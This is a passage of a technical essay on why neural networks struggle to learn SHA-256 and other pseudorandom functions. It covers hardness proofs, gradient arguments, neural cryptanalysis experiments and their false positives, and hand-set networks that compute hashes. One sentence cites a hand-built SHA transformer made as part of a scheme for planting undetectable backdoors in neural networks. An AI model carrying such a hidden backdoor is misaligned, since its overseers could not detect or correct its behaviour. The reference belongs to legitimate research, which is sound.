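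Even slight success would be easy to detect, because the test can score a learner on many new inputs instead of one. A learner with 51 per cent accuracy has e = 0.01. With 40,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points, so a threshold of 50.5 per cent is two standard errors from both the learner's accuracy and the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The proof holds wherever the examples come from, even if the learner chooses its own inputs, because the test can request f at any input and pass on the answer. Goldreich and colleagues considered a learner that also chooses the input it is tested on. After seeing the function's values at inputs of its choice, the learner names a new input and must decide whether the string it receives is the function's true value there or a random one. They proved that a family resists every such learner if and only if it passes every efficient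 test.

Knowing the algorithm doesn't help the learner either. Only the key is secret under the definition, so a network that already contained a perfect implementation of SHA-256 would still have to find the 256-bit key s.

The obstacle to learning F_s is computation, not the number of examples. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that a number of random examples proportional to the length of the key is enough in principle. In the SHA-256 family, each one-bit label rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so some 300 examples would almost certainly leave only the right one. But finding it by trying keys takes up to 2^256 attempts.

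### How small the hard functions can be

Computations shorter than SHA-256 can also be unlearnable. Theorists have found families of very small circuits and shallow neural networks that are hard to learn, although the results rest on different assumptions.

Michael Kearns and Valiant started from public-key encryption, in which only decryption needs the private key. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt random messages to produce any number of training examples for the decryption function, each pairing a ciphertext with its message. A learner that succeeded on these examples could read other people's messages, so the decryption function of a secure system must be hard to learn.

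Servedio works through their argument for RSA with exponent 3, where encryption cubes the message modulo a product N of two large primes. In a toy version with N = 5 × 11 = 55, the message 2 encrypts to 8. Decryption raises 8 to the power 27, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. The exponent 27 is easy to compute from the factors 5 and 11, but the assumption is that decryption is infeasible without the factors when N is large.

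Computing a large power takes a long chain of multiplications, so the decryption function seems to need a deep circuit. Kearns and Valiant shortened the chain by moving part of the work into the input. They supplied y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on along with the ciphertext y, so that decryption only has to multiply some of them together. For example, y²⁷ is the product of y¹⁶, y⁸, y² and y. A learner could compute these powers itself, so supplying them does not make the task easier to learn, but it makes the target function much simpler. This let them prove that if problems such as factoring are hard, no efficient learner exists for Boolean formulas, for finite automata or for constant-depth circuits of majority gates.

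A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, so it is a simple artificial neuron. In *Number theoretic constructions of efficient pseudo random functions*, Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions that are pseudorandom if factoring numbers of a special form is hard. According to Servedio, majority circuits of depth 5 can compute these functions, so such circuits are hard to learn even when the learner chooses the inputs. All these proofs would lose their basis if the unnamed public-key weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 made factoring easy.

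*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) relies on an assumption about pseudorandom generators instead of factoring. The generator has a secret string and a public list of small groups of positions in that string. For each group, it applies a fixed rule to the secret bits at those positions and outputs one bit. One proposed rule XORs a few of the bits with the majority of the others. The assumption is that, if the rule is well chosen, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the outputs from coin flips. For a learner, a group of positions is the input, the output bit is the label and the secret string is the key.

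Each label depends on only a few secret bits, so a small network can compute it. Under this assumption, networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn for some input distributions, even if the number of hidden neurons grows arbitrarily slowly with the input length. The networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Daniely and Vardi also proved that somewhat deeper networks are hard to learn when the inputs have a normal distribution.

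Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, reduced the number of hidden layers needed for a hardness result with normally distributed inputs from three to two. They assumed that learning with rounding is hard. In that problem, the key and the input are both lists of numbers modulo q, and the label is the sum of their entry-by-entry products modulo q, rounded to a coarser scale. Without the rounding, linear algebra would recover the key. The problem is related to lattices, and several proposals for quantum-resistant encryption rely on it.

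| Functions that are hard to learn | Assumption | Public-key assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits of polynomial size, even with chosen inputs | one-way functions exist | no |
| Formulas, automata, constant-depth majority circuits | RSA or factoring is hard | yes |
| Majority circuits of depth 5, even with chosen inputs | factoring is hard | yes |
| ReLU networks with one hidden layer, for some input distributions | local generators exist (Daniely and Vardi) | no |
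| ReLU networks with two hidden layers, normal inputs | learning with rounding is hard (Chen and colleagues) | lattice problem, also used for public-key encryption |
| ReLU networks of constant depth, even with chosen inputs | a Diffie–Hellman or lattice problem is hard (Chen and colleagues) | yes |

These theorems show that every learner fails on some functions that shallow networks can compute. The hard functions have carefully constructed weights, so the theorems do not imply that typical shallow networks are hard to learn.

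Real data are not random bit strings. Images, for instance, may lie close to a curved surface of much lower dimension than the number of pixels. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) proved that learning remains hard on some such surfaces, even with a limit on how sharply they bend, because a gently bending curve can still pass through exponentially many regions of the input space. Learning becomes easy if a feasible number of examples covers the surface so densely that each new input is close to one of them. The learner can then copy the label of the nearest example, since the output of the network that produces the labels changes little over short distances. Copying the nearest label does not work for a hash-derived property, because the avalanche effect makes the labels of neighbouring inputs unrelated.

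### Why gradients reveal so little about the target

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the average error. The gradient lists how fast that error changes with each weight. A separate argument, which needs no cryptographic assumption but covers fewer learners, shows why gradient descent fails on some functions.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, asked how much the gradient depends on the target function h. Let p(x) be the network's output and let g(x) be the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights. For the squared error, the average error and its gradient are

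```
F = E[ ½ (p(x) − h(x))² ]
∇F = E[ p(x) g(x) ] − E[ h(x) g(x) ]
```

where E is the average over inputs. The term E[p(x) g(x)] is the same for every target, so everything the gradient reveals about h is in E[h(x) g(x)]. This is a list of correlations between the target and the network's derivatives.

Now suppose that h is one of a large set H of functions with values +1 and −1, any two of which are uncorrelated. A fixed function can't correlate strongly with many of them at once. If g_j is the derivative for weight j, its squared correlations with all the members of H add up to at most the average of g_j². Their mean over the members is therefore at most that average divided by |H|, the number of functions in H. Adding up over all the weights gives

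```
variance of the gradient over targets ≤ G² / |H|
```

where G² is a bound on the average squared length of g(x). The bound holds for any architecture, so a wider or deeper network cannot evade it except by having an enormous G.

Parities are the standard example. There are 2^d parities of d bits, one for each subset of the bits. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, because their XOR is the parity of a non-empty set of bits, which is 1 for exactly half of all inputs. So the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most G/2^(d/2).

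For d = 30, that is G/32,768. A gradient estimated from m examples has random error of about G/√m, so training would need around a billion examples per step for the signal to match the noise. Averaging over all inputs would remove this noise but not the rounding error. Single-precision arithmetic has a relative precision of about 2^(−24), so rounding is likely to erase the signal for parities of more than about 48 bits.

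Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is wide enough to compute any parity of d bits exactly. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time.

The argument extends to functions that look random, because a truly random function typically correlates as weakly with a fixed g_j as a random parity does. Functions in a keyed family usually have some correlation with each other, but *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) analyses targets that are only almost pairwise independent. We can't prove that the variance for the keyed SHA-256 family is as small as 2^(−64), but if it were large enough for a feasible computation to measure, measuring it would break the family by distinguishing it from random functions.

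Showing that the gradient varies little between targets at each setting of the weights is not enough to prove that training fails, because a training run visits many settings. The usual proof adds a small error to each gradient the learner receives. If the error can hide the difference between targets, every step can follow the gradient averaged over all targets, and the final network is the same whichever target was the true one. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) gives this proof for a finite training set, although its main result is that a network can learn parity when it is also trained on the intermediate steps.

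Unlike a keyed hash, a parity is easy to learn without gradients. Suppose the label is the XOR of an unknown subset of three bits, and the inputs 110, 011 and 001 all have label 1. The input 001 shows that bit 3 is in the subset. Then 011 shows that bit 2 is not in it, and 110 shows that bit 1 is in it. This method, Gaussian elimination, needs only a number of examples proportional to d for d bits. It works because it uses individual examples exactly, while the proof about gradients applies to averages over many examples.

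Gradient descent on very small batches can exploit the same fact. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon, in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), showed that it can learn parities in polynomial time from a specially prepared starting network that is the same for every parity. The preparation makes the network simulate a general-purpose computer, which can then run Gaussian elimination (Shoshani and Shamir, *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, 2025). Nobody initialises networks like this in practice. Even this method would fail for a pseudorandom family, because the network would have no efficient learning algorithm to simulate.

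### One fixed public function

No theorem shows that neural networks cannot learn SHA-256. Taken literally, that claim is false, because a trivial learner can ignore its examples and output the published SHA-256 program, which is correct on every input.

The definition of a pseudorandom function family excludes single functions for the same reason. A test with SHA-256 built in could query the function on "abc" and compare the result with SHA-256's digest. Bogdanov and Rosen write that it "does not make sense to require pseudorandomness from a single fixed function".

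*The subset parity learning problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains the condition by describing the theorem for parities as a game. Player A secretly picks a random subset of the bits. Player B must commit to an architecture, a way of setting the initial weights and a training procedure before receiving any examples. If B knew the subset beforehand, B could build it into the network, and with SHA-256, B does know the function beforehand.

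A claim about one fixed function therefore has to specify the learner. The theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concerns a random parity and doesn't exclude success on a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits, but in practice that parity is no easier to learn. Shoshani and Shamir proved a result about fixed parities for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random normal starting weights, trained by gradient descent with some added noise. For every fixed parity of k bits, training needs a number of steps exponential in k to achieve anything useful.

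The proof shows that random weights almost always lead to tiny gradients. The gradient for a hidden unit depends on the correlation between the parity and the condition that the unit's weighted sum is positive. For random weights, the average square of this correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). Some weights give a much larger correlation, such as equal weights on exactly the right bits, but training resembles a random walk and is very unlikely to find them. The theorem's constants are loose, so it guarantees failure only for parities of hundreds of bits or more, whereas experiments stall at about 30. The theorem also uses a simplified error function.

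Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for a bit of SHA-256. The best argument relies on the keyed family, in which the first digest bit of 256 zeros followed by x is the member whose key is all zeros. If the family is pseudorandom, an efficient learner must fail on nearly all keys, though it could still succeed on this one. A standard network will probably fail on this one too, though that is not proven, because its random starting weights contain no information about SHA-256 and there is no evident reason it would do better with a key of zeros than with a random key.

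A researcher can avoid the problem with little extra work by drawing a random key, putting it in front of every input and taking the labels from the resulting digests. The theorem then applies to the experiment, assuming keyed SHA-256 is pseudorandom, even if the network was previously trained on descriptions of the algorithm.

### A short program that is hard to find

Alan Turing described a similar puzzle in 1950, in a passage that Bogdanov and Rosen use as their epigraph. He had written a small, fixed program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. The challenge was hard only for people who had not seen the program.

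SHA-256 is a short program too. Suppose a compact version takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. There are about 2^8,001 programs of that length or less. As in the counting argument for conjunctions, a program that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs agrees with 560,000 random examples with probability below 0.99^560,000, which is less than 2^(−8,100). It is therefore almost certain that every program of up to 8,000 bits that fits all the examples is at least 99 per cent accurate. A laptop can compute 560,000 digests in under a second, so a shortage of examples is not what makes SHA-256 hard to learn.

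The difficulty is finding the program. The computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of L bits about 2^(−L) of the computing time. It checks each program's output against the examples and stops when one fits them all. The search takes at most about 2^L times as long as the correct program would take alone. For an 8,000-bit program, this factor is about 10^2,408, so the search would never finish in practice.

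However, the factor does not grow with the length of the input. Since PAC learning defines efficiency by how running time grows, Levin's search counts as an efficient learner for any single fast program, even without being given the algorithm. A realistic statement about SHA-256 must therefore be about actual amounts of computation, not growth rates.

Levin's search also shows that having the algorithm is a matter of degree, measured by the number of bits still missing. A learner that has all of SHA-256 except one 32-bit round constant can try all 4.3 billion values, rejecting each wrong one after two examples on average, which would take a laptop a few hours. With eight constants missing, the same search would take 2^256 attempts. Gradient descent does not search by listing programs, and no theorem rules out that it could find SHA-256 faster than a search that does.

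## What happens when neural networks are trained on hash functions?

Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether gradient descent can learn SHA-256. Few people have published the most direct one, which is to train a network to predict digest bits from the input. The undated *Hard To Learn Cryptography Dataset* pairs random ten-letter strings with the first ten bits of their SHA-256 digests. Its creator trained a network with two hidden layers of 140 units on these pairs. The network's average error was 0.4899 per bit, compared with exactly 0.5 for a network that always answers 0.5. The dataset's description calls this an overfitting error, so it was probably measured on the training examples, where a little memorising would explain the gain.

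Researchers more often train a network to invert a hash function, which means finding a message with a given digest, or to distinguish the function's digests from random bits.

### Inverting a few rounds

In *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds*, Goncharov (2019) tried to invert MD5, SHA-1, SHA-256 and Keccak, the basis of SHA-3. The network received a digest and output a message, and the training error was the distance between that message's digest and the digest it had received.

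Gradient descent can't use this error directly, because a small change to a weight either leaves every bit of the proposed message the same or flips one outright. Goncharov therefore let a bit take any value between 0 and 1 and extended the hash's operations to such "fuzzy" bits:

```
NOT a    =  1 − a
a AND b  =  ab
a XOR b  =  a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b
```

These formulas give the usual results for ordinary bits and are smooth between 0 and 1, so the gradient can pass back through the whole hash to the network. The training procedure therefore contained the hash algorithm, which a learner that sees only examples does not have. Fuzzy values also drift towards ½ as operations accumulate, which weakens the method. After 20 rounds of SHA-1, changing one message bit from 0 to a trillionth pushed a digest bit to ½, where it carries no information.

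After training, Goncharov rounded the messages proposed for 1,024 new targets to ordinary bits, hashed them, and counted the wrong digest bits. Random messages provided the baseline.

| Hash | Rounds | Message length (bits) | Wrong bits, network | Wrong bits, random message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 | 1 | 32 | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| SHA-1 | 5 | 160 | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| MD5 | 1 | 32 | 5.5 | 16.0 |
| MD5 | 4 | 128 | 53.1 | 63.9 |
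| SHA-256 | 1 | 32 | 6.1 | 32.0 |
| SHA-256 | 2 | 64 | 40.8 | 64.1 |
| SHA-256 | 4 | 128 | 110.0 | 128.1 |
| Keccak | 1 | 64 | 0 | 120.1 |
| Keccak | 2 | 64 | 127.6 | 128.2 |

At four rounds of SHA-256, the network matched an average of 146 of the 256 digest bits, compared with 128 for guessing. The standard error is about 0.25 bits, so the gain is real, though useless to an attacker. On Keccak, the network scored perfectly at one round but statistically no better than guessing at two. On SHA-1, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing at seven or eight rounds for messages longer than 160 bits.

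Addition was the main obstacle. When Goncharov replaced the additions in two-round SHA-1 with XORs, the network inverted every test digest exactly, whereas with the additions it got 13 bits wrong on average. Even when it just had to find two 32-bit numbers with a given sum, it was exactly right in only about half of the tests.

These failures are weak evidence of the hashes' strength. The networks failed to invert four-round SHA-256 for a 128-bit message, but anyone who knows the algorithm can do so exactly with a short calculation. The digest reveals the value of register a after each of the four rounds, and each value gives one message word by subtraction.

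### Recognising reduced-round digests

Sheppard (2026), in *Round-Reduced SHA-256 Learnability*, gave a small convolutional network the easier task of telling whether a single digest came from the full SHA-256 or from a version with fewer rounds. This type of network scans its input with the same small filters at every position. Its accuracy was almost 100 per cent for one to three rounds and fell to 50 per cent at four. The result was the same in all five runs, three with 200,000 examples and two with 500,000.

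The sudden drop occurs because it takes four rounds to replace all eight registers. After three rounds, two of the eight digest words are still the same for every message, and the network only had to recognise them. After the fourth round, no word is constant.

At four rounds, however, the digests still have an obvious pattern. The fourth digest word contains the value that register a received in the first round, T₁ + T₂, and the eighth contains the value that register e received, d + T₁. Only T₁ depends on the message, so subtracting the eighth word from the fourth cancels it and, for one-block messages, always leaves acafcdcc. The last bits of the two words therefore always agree, while in digests of the full function they agree half the time. A classifier that compared just those two bits would be 75 per cent accurate, and one that subtracted the whole words would almost never be wrong.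 A similar but longer calculation works for up to seven rounds.

Sheppard's network scored at chance on all these versions. At rounds four to seven, the digests contain a pattern that identifies them, but the network failed to learn it from half a million examples.

Sheppard also trained on digests of the full 64-round function and random bits. With 4 million examples, 800,000 of them held out for testing, accuracy was 50.006 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 49.90 to 50.12). The stated resolution of 0.22 per cent equals about 0.11 percentage points of accuracy, because it is on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100.

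Sheppard did this project alone, with small models and about 16 hours of computing on ordinary processors, and presents it as a personal exploration, not as cryptographic research. The code and results are public, and the null result on the full function is what any cryptographer would expect. Most usefully, the project pairs every null result with a positive control, a low-round version on which the network has to succeed, and a negative control, such as random bits against random bits, on which it has to fail.

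### Block ciphers and chosen differences

Cryptanalysts have applied neural networks much more thoroughly to block ciphers, which encrypt blocks of fixed size with a secret key. This work grew quickly after 2019, when Aron Gohr trained networks on Speck32/64, a small cipher with 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. Like SHA-256, Speck relies on additions, rotations and XORs. *SoK*, a survey of the field's first five years by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, reports that 178 publications had cited Gohr's paper by May 2024.

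Gohr's network takes two ciphertexts produced with the same key and classifies whether their plaintexts differ by a fixed XOR difference, chosen by the researcher, or by a random one. Each case makes up half of the pairs. On up to eight rounds, Gohr's networks did this more accurately than the classical method, which uses only the difference between the ciphertexts.

Such a network can help recover a key. The attacker guesses the key of the last round, uses it to decrypt both ciphertexts by one round, and passes the result to the network. The decrypted pairs show the pattern the network has learned if the guess is right, and look random if it is wrong. Gohr used this method to attack 11 rounds faster than anyone had before.

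This is much easier than predicting a digest bit. Suppose that, for a well-chosen difference, some output bit differs between the two messages 60 per cent of the time. A classifier that looks only at whether the bit differs is then right 55 per cent of the time. By combining 400 pairs from the same source, it would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But knowing that a bit tends to flip doesn't reveal whether it is 0 or 1 for either message. A learner that predicts digest bits can't combine examples in this way, because each message has its own label and hashing it again gives the same answer.

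Even with this help, the networks fail beyond a limited number of rounds. The limit for Speck32/64 was eight until Yuan, Xu and colleagues reached nine by preprocessing the data (*Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, 2025). This was the first improvement in neural distinguishers for the cipher since 2019.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such limits. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Related-Key Multi-Pair Neural Distinguishers*, tested four other ciphers and found a boundary for each, beyond which accuracy quickly fell to chance. A measure of how well the two kinds of data separate, computed without a neural network, fell sharply at the same point. They conclude that the signal in the data, not the model's capacity, sets the limit. But their measure starts from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and would miss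 many patterns that a more suitable calculation could find. The ninth round of Speck is another reason for caution, since preprocessing can only make an existing signal easier to find.

Peyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Mismatch between Neural-Discovered Differential-Linear Features and Long-Round Distinguisher Construction* that they know of no clear case in which neural methods reach more rounds than the best comparable classical analysis. They also report that when a network receives only the difference between two ciphertexts, researchers can interpret what it learns as a type of pattern that cryptanalysts already use.

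### Random-looking sequences that networks do learn

A sequence can look random to a person and still be learnable. A linear congruential generator, one of the oldest sources of pseudorandom numbers, computes each number from the previous one:

```
xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m
```

The linear congruential generator x → (5x + 3) mod 16, started at 7, produces 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and then repeats. Odd and even numbers alternate in this arbitrary-looking order, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat the pattern 3, 2, 1, 0. Numbers four places apart always differ by 4, counting modulo 16. When the modulus is a power of two and the sequence reaches every value before repeating, the lowest bit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, the next every 8, and so on.

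Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found that transformers exploit this. The researchers trained them on sequences with many values of a and c and tested them on values not seen in training. For m = 2,048, one layer with a single attention head was enough. Its accuracy rose in steps, at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th numbers and so on, because the network copies the lowest k bits from the number 2^k places back and predicts the rest from the simpler sequence that remains. With a fixed modulus, the method worked up to m = 2^32. When the modulus was also new to the network, it worked up to 2^16 and needed at least three layers.

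Permuted congruential generators, one of which is the default in the Python library NumPy, use the same recurrence but scramble its output to hide the pattern. NumPy's variant XORs the upper half of the state into the lower half, rotates the result by an amount that depends on the top bits, and outputs only that half. Tao and Barkeshli (2025) showed in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* that transformers learned small versions of these generators too. For a modulus m, the networks needed to see about ½√m numbers of a sequence before their accuracy passed 90 per cent, or 1,024 numbers for the largest modulus, 2^22. In another test, they predicted a plain congruential generator that output only the top bit of its 16-bit state, and reached 95 per cent accuracy by the 256th bit.

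So shifts, XORs, rotations and discarded bits do not by themselves prevent a network from learning to predict a pseudorandom number generator. SHA-256 uses many of the same operations, but it mixes its state for 64 rounds, while a generator applies them once per output to a state that follows a very regular pattern. A network that predicts a generator also receives hundreds of outputs from the same sequence, and hashes of separate messages provide no such history.

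The generators in these experiments were also too small to pass demanding statistical tests. BigCrush, a standard set of such tests, draws many billions of numbers, but a generator with 2^22 states repeats itself after about 4 million. NumPy's version has m = 2^128, and if the ½√m rule still held at that size, a network would need to see 2^63 numbers. The experiments show that networks can learn some sequences that look random to people, but not that they can learn sequences that pass the best tests.

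### How false positives arise

In their survey, Gerault and colleagues challenge several reports that a network has learned a full-strength cipher or hash. One paper claimed a distinguisher for seven rounds of a version of the cipher GIFT based on 65 per cent accuracy on the training data, but accuracy on validation data was 50.02 per cent because the network had only memorised examples. Another paper reported over 90 per cent accuracy on all 28 rounds of GIFT-64 and 100 per cent on the full cipher PRIDE, using a simple network and about a million samples. Gerault and colleagues reply that such claims need extraordinary evidence, which the paper does not provide. They do not identify the error, but a leaked label could produce scores like these. For instance, if the program that generates the data formats the two classes differently, a network can tell them apart without learning anything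 about the cipher.

Unequal class sizes can also mislead. In another experiment, Sheppard hashed values repeatedly until the sequence entered a loop, and trained a network to predict from the starting value which of four ranges the number of steps would fall into. It was right 35.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four equally common ranges. But the ranges were not equally common, and the network had learned to answer with the most common one. When Sheppard shuffled the training labels, which removed any link between starting values and step counts, the score was still 35.4 per cent. In an earlier version of the experiment without this control, the score had been reported as a success.

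Short inputs create a different problem, because the same ones turn up in both training and testing. With 16-bit messages, Goncharov's network exactly inverted 997 of 1,024 two-round Keccak digests. There are only 65,536 such messages, and up to half of them could have occurred in training, so memorization alone doesn't explain the score, but the test doesn't show how much it contributed. With 24-bit messages, the network got 123 of the 256 bits wrong, which is close to guessing.

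Running many tests also produces some successes by chance. In Sheppard's experiments on four or more rounds, one of 55 results was significantly above chance, at 50.57 per cent for six rounds. With 95 per cent confidence intervals, one or two such results in 55 should occur by luck.

A preprint by Trauth (2026), *Topological Collapse*, has several of these problems. Trauth claims to locate the passwords behind MD5 and SHA-256 digests inside the layers of a neural network, with up to 100 per cent accuracy. The method converts each character of a password to eight bits and searches for that pattern in a layer's activations, which are also converted to bits. This requires knowing the password in advance, and Trauth acknowledges the dependence on "prior knowledge of the password string".

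Random bits would give much the same result. One of the layers has 1,024 bits, so an eight-bit pattern can start at 1,017 places in it. Each place matches a given character with probability 1/256, so a character should appear about four times by chance. The 20 characters of one test password should therefore appear about 79 times in total, and Trauth reports 78. The chance that all 20 characters appear in such a layer is about two in three, and Trauth searched dozens of layers. The counts for other passwords are further from this estimate, such as 56 matches against an expected 44, which is unsurprising if the bits are not perfectly balanced.

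The method also gives no way to tell a wrong answer from a right one. In one analysis it found 59 characters, of which 32 were in the password and 27 were not. There are only 62 letters and digits. To support the claim, Trauth would have to recover a password from its digest without knowing the password beforehand, which the preprint lists as an open problem.

### What a null result bounds

A null result applies only to one trained network, a given amount of data, and effects above a given size. That size is the easiest of these limits to calculate, because it follows from the standard error of the score. A test needs a million held-out examples for an advantage of 0.1 percentage points to equal two standard errors, and a hundred million for an advantage of 0.01 points.

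A larger test set doesn't help if the network failed to learn a pattern that was there, and whether it learns the pattern can depend on details of the training. Gohr's distinguisher for eight-round Speck needed a special procedure that trained the network in stages. Later researchers got the same accuracy by taking the best network for each number of rounds and continuing its training on Speck with one more round.

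Tao and Barkeshli saw the same effect with permuted generators. When they trained a network from scratch on a modulus of 2^20, its accuracy was still only 4 per cent after 75,000 steps. A network with the same architecture that had first learned the modulus 2^18 learned the larger one within the same number of steps. A researcher who had tried only the first method could have wrongly concluded that the task was unlearnable.

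A positive control guards against this, but only for patterns about as hard to find as the one in the control. Sheppard's controls were low-round digests that a network can recognise by their constant words. Digests of four to seven rounds would have been a stricter control, because they contain a known pattern that takes some arithmetic to find. The network missed that pattern with up to 500,000 examples. Unless it would have found the pattern with the larger training set, its null result on the full SHA-256 rules out only very simple regularities, and does not rule out one as hard to find as a fixed difference between two digest words.

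## Can a network compute a hash that it could not learn from examples?

A network can compute SHA-256 even if no practical amount of training on inputs and digests would teach it to. Anyone who knows the algorithm can set the weights by hand. Training may also work with intermediate supervision, in which the examples include the intermediate values of the computation as well as the digest.

### Setting the weights by hand

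SHA-256 operates on bits, and a few ReLU units can reproduce each of its operations exactly. Every variable below is 0 or 1, and s stands for a + b + c:

```
NOT x         =  1 − x
x AND y       =  ReLU(x + y − 1)
x XOR y       =  x + y − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)
Ch(e, f, g)   =  ReLU(e + f − 1) + ReLU(g − e)
Maj(a, b, c)  =  ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2)
XOR of a,b,c  =  s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)
```

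For AND, the sum x + y − 1 is 1 if both bits are 1. Otherwise it is 0 or −1, and the ReLU outputs 0. The XOR of two bits is their sum, except that 1 + 1 has to give 0, so the formula subtracts 2 when both bits are 1. Each formula needs only one hidden layer, because the next layer can form the weighted sums. Rotations and shifts need no units, since they only change which units are connected.

Addition takes more work because each carry depends on the one below it. A network that computes the carries one at a time, with the Maj formula, needs 32 layers to add two 32-bit words.

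A wider layer can find all the carries at once. The carry into position i is 1 exactly when the lowest i bits of the two words, read as numbers, add up to at least 2^i. If Sᵢ is that sum, then

```
cᵢ = ReLU(Sᵢ − 2^i + 1) − ReLU(Sᵢ − 2^i)
zᵢ = xᵢ + yᵢ + cᵢ − 2·cᵢ₊₁
```

where zᵢ is bit i of the result. For 0111 + 0001, the sums S₁ to S₄ are 2, 4, 8 and 8. The first three reach their thresholds of 2, 4 and 8, and the last falls short of 16, so the carries are 1, 1, 1 and 0 and the result is 1000.

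The same method adds several words together. In each round of SHA-256, the new value of register a is the sum of seven words: h, Σ₁(e), Ch, Kₜ, Wₜ, Σ₀(a) and Maj. The carry into a position can be as large as 6, so the network compares Sᵢ with six thresholds instead of one. Each round takes two layers, one for the bitwise functions and one for the additions. The same layers can also compute the message schedule. With one more layer for the final addition, a network of 129 hidden layers, each with fewer than 2,000 units, correctly computes the digest of every one-block message.

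The sums in this network approach 2^35, so it needs double-precision numbers, which hold 53 significant bits. Language models usually run at much lower precision, so they would have to add the words in smaller pieces, which takes more layers.

*Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes a transformer built this way as part of a scheme for planting undetectable backdoors in such networks. Each bit of the message has its own position. Attention layers move bits between positions to perform rotations, and feed-forward layers compute the gates. The adder finds the carries, shifts them one place and adds them back in. It repeats this 32 times even if no carries are left, because the network cannot stop early. With 600 additions per block, that makes 19,200 carry steps in a row. The network's digest of "hello world" matches the one from Python's standard library. The trading firm Jane Street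 has published a network that computes MD5, which a later section discusses.

### How many layers a hash needs

Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, measured the size of such networks more systematically. They used a compiler that turns an algorithm into a circuit of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. Their main example was Keccak, whose state consists of 25 words of w bits. For r rounds and a single block of input, they found

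```
depth = 6r + 2
width = 275w
```

The width comes from a step in which each of the 25w state bits becomes the XOR of 11 bits. Threshold gates can compute this XOR by counting the 1s. For each k from 1 to 11, one gate outputs 1 if at least k of the bits are 1, and the next layer alternately adds and subtracts the gates' outputs. If five bits are 1, only the first five gates output 1, so the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. This step takes two of the six layers in each round.

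SHA-3 uses a version of Keccak with 24 rounds and 64-bit words, so the formulas give a depth of 146 and a width of 17,600. Domunco and colleagues compiled a 24-round circuit with 16-bit words, and it had exactly 146 layers. Some of their other circuits had one or two fewer layers than predicted, because the compiler drops a layer when a round constant is zero. Their width formula matched every configuration in their tables, but those configurations used words of only 2 or 4 bits, so the width of 17,600 is an extrapolation.

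Current language models seem to have a similar number of layers, though the leading companies do not publish these figures for their newest models. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers, and DeepSeek-V3 has 61. The depth of 146 is also partly due to the compiler. ReLU units can compute the 11-bit XOR in one layer and the rest of the round in another, so 24 rounds could fit into 48 layers of about the same width. Depth alone therefore doesn't rule out a large language model computing a full Keccak hash in one forward pass, although its layers are also needed for other computations.

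The depth grows with the number of rounds because each round starts from the result of the previous one. A network could avoid some of this depth by storing answers in a table, since one hidden layer can compute any function of n bits if it has a unit for each of the 2^n inputs. After one round of Keccak, each bit depends on up to 33 bits of the state, and a table for those would need 8.6 billion units. After two rounds, each bit can depend on about a thousand bits, and a table for those would be too large to build. No one knows of a circuit that merges many rounds into a few layers, though nobody has proved that it's impossible.

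Longer messages also add depth if the hash processes its blocks in a chain, as SHA-256 does. A Merkle tree adds less depth because it hashes the blocks in parallel and then combines the results in pairs. In the toy versions that Domunco and colleagues compiled, a chain of four blocks needed 38 layers and a width of 562, while a tree of four blocks needed 26 layers and a width of 2,200.

### Why showing the steps helps

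People often doubt that gradient descent could find such weights, because a nearly correct network would score no higher than a completely wrong one. A network with a single rotation wrong would produce digests that match the true ones no better than guesses, so gradient descent would have no signal to follow.

This is a good argument about training on digests alone. But if the training data also contain the registers after each round, a network that gets Ch right and Σ₁ wrong scores better than one that gets both wrong. Each intermediate value is also a much simpler function of the values just before it than the digest is of the message.

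Parity is the clearest example, because gradient descent fails on it without the intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* splits the parity of k bits into a tree of two-bit parities. For eight bits, the network first outputs the parities of four pairs, then combines those in pairs, and reaches the answer at the seventh step. During training it receives the correct earlier values at each step, a method called teacher forcing. The paper proves that one gradient update is then enough to learn any such parity.

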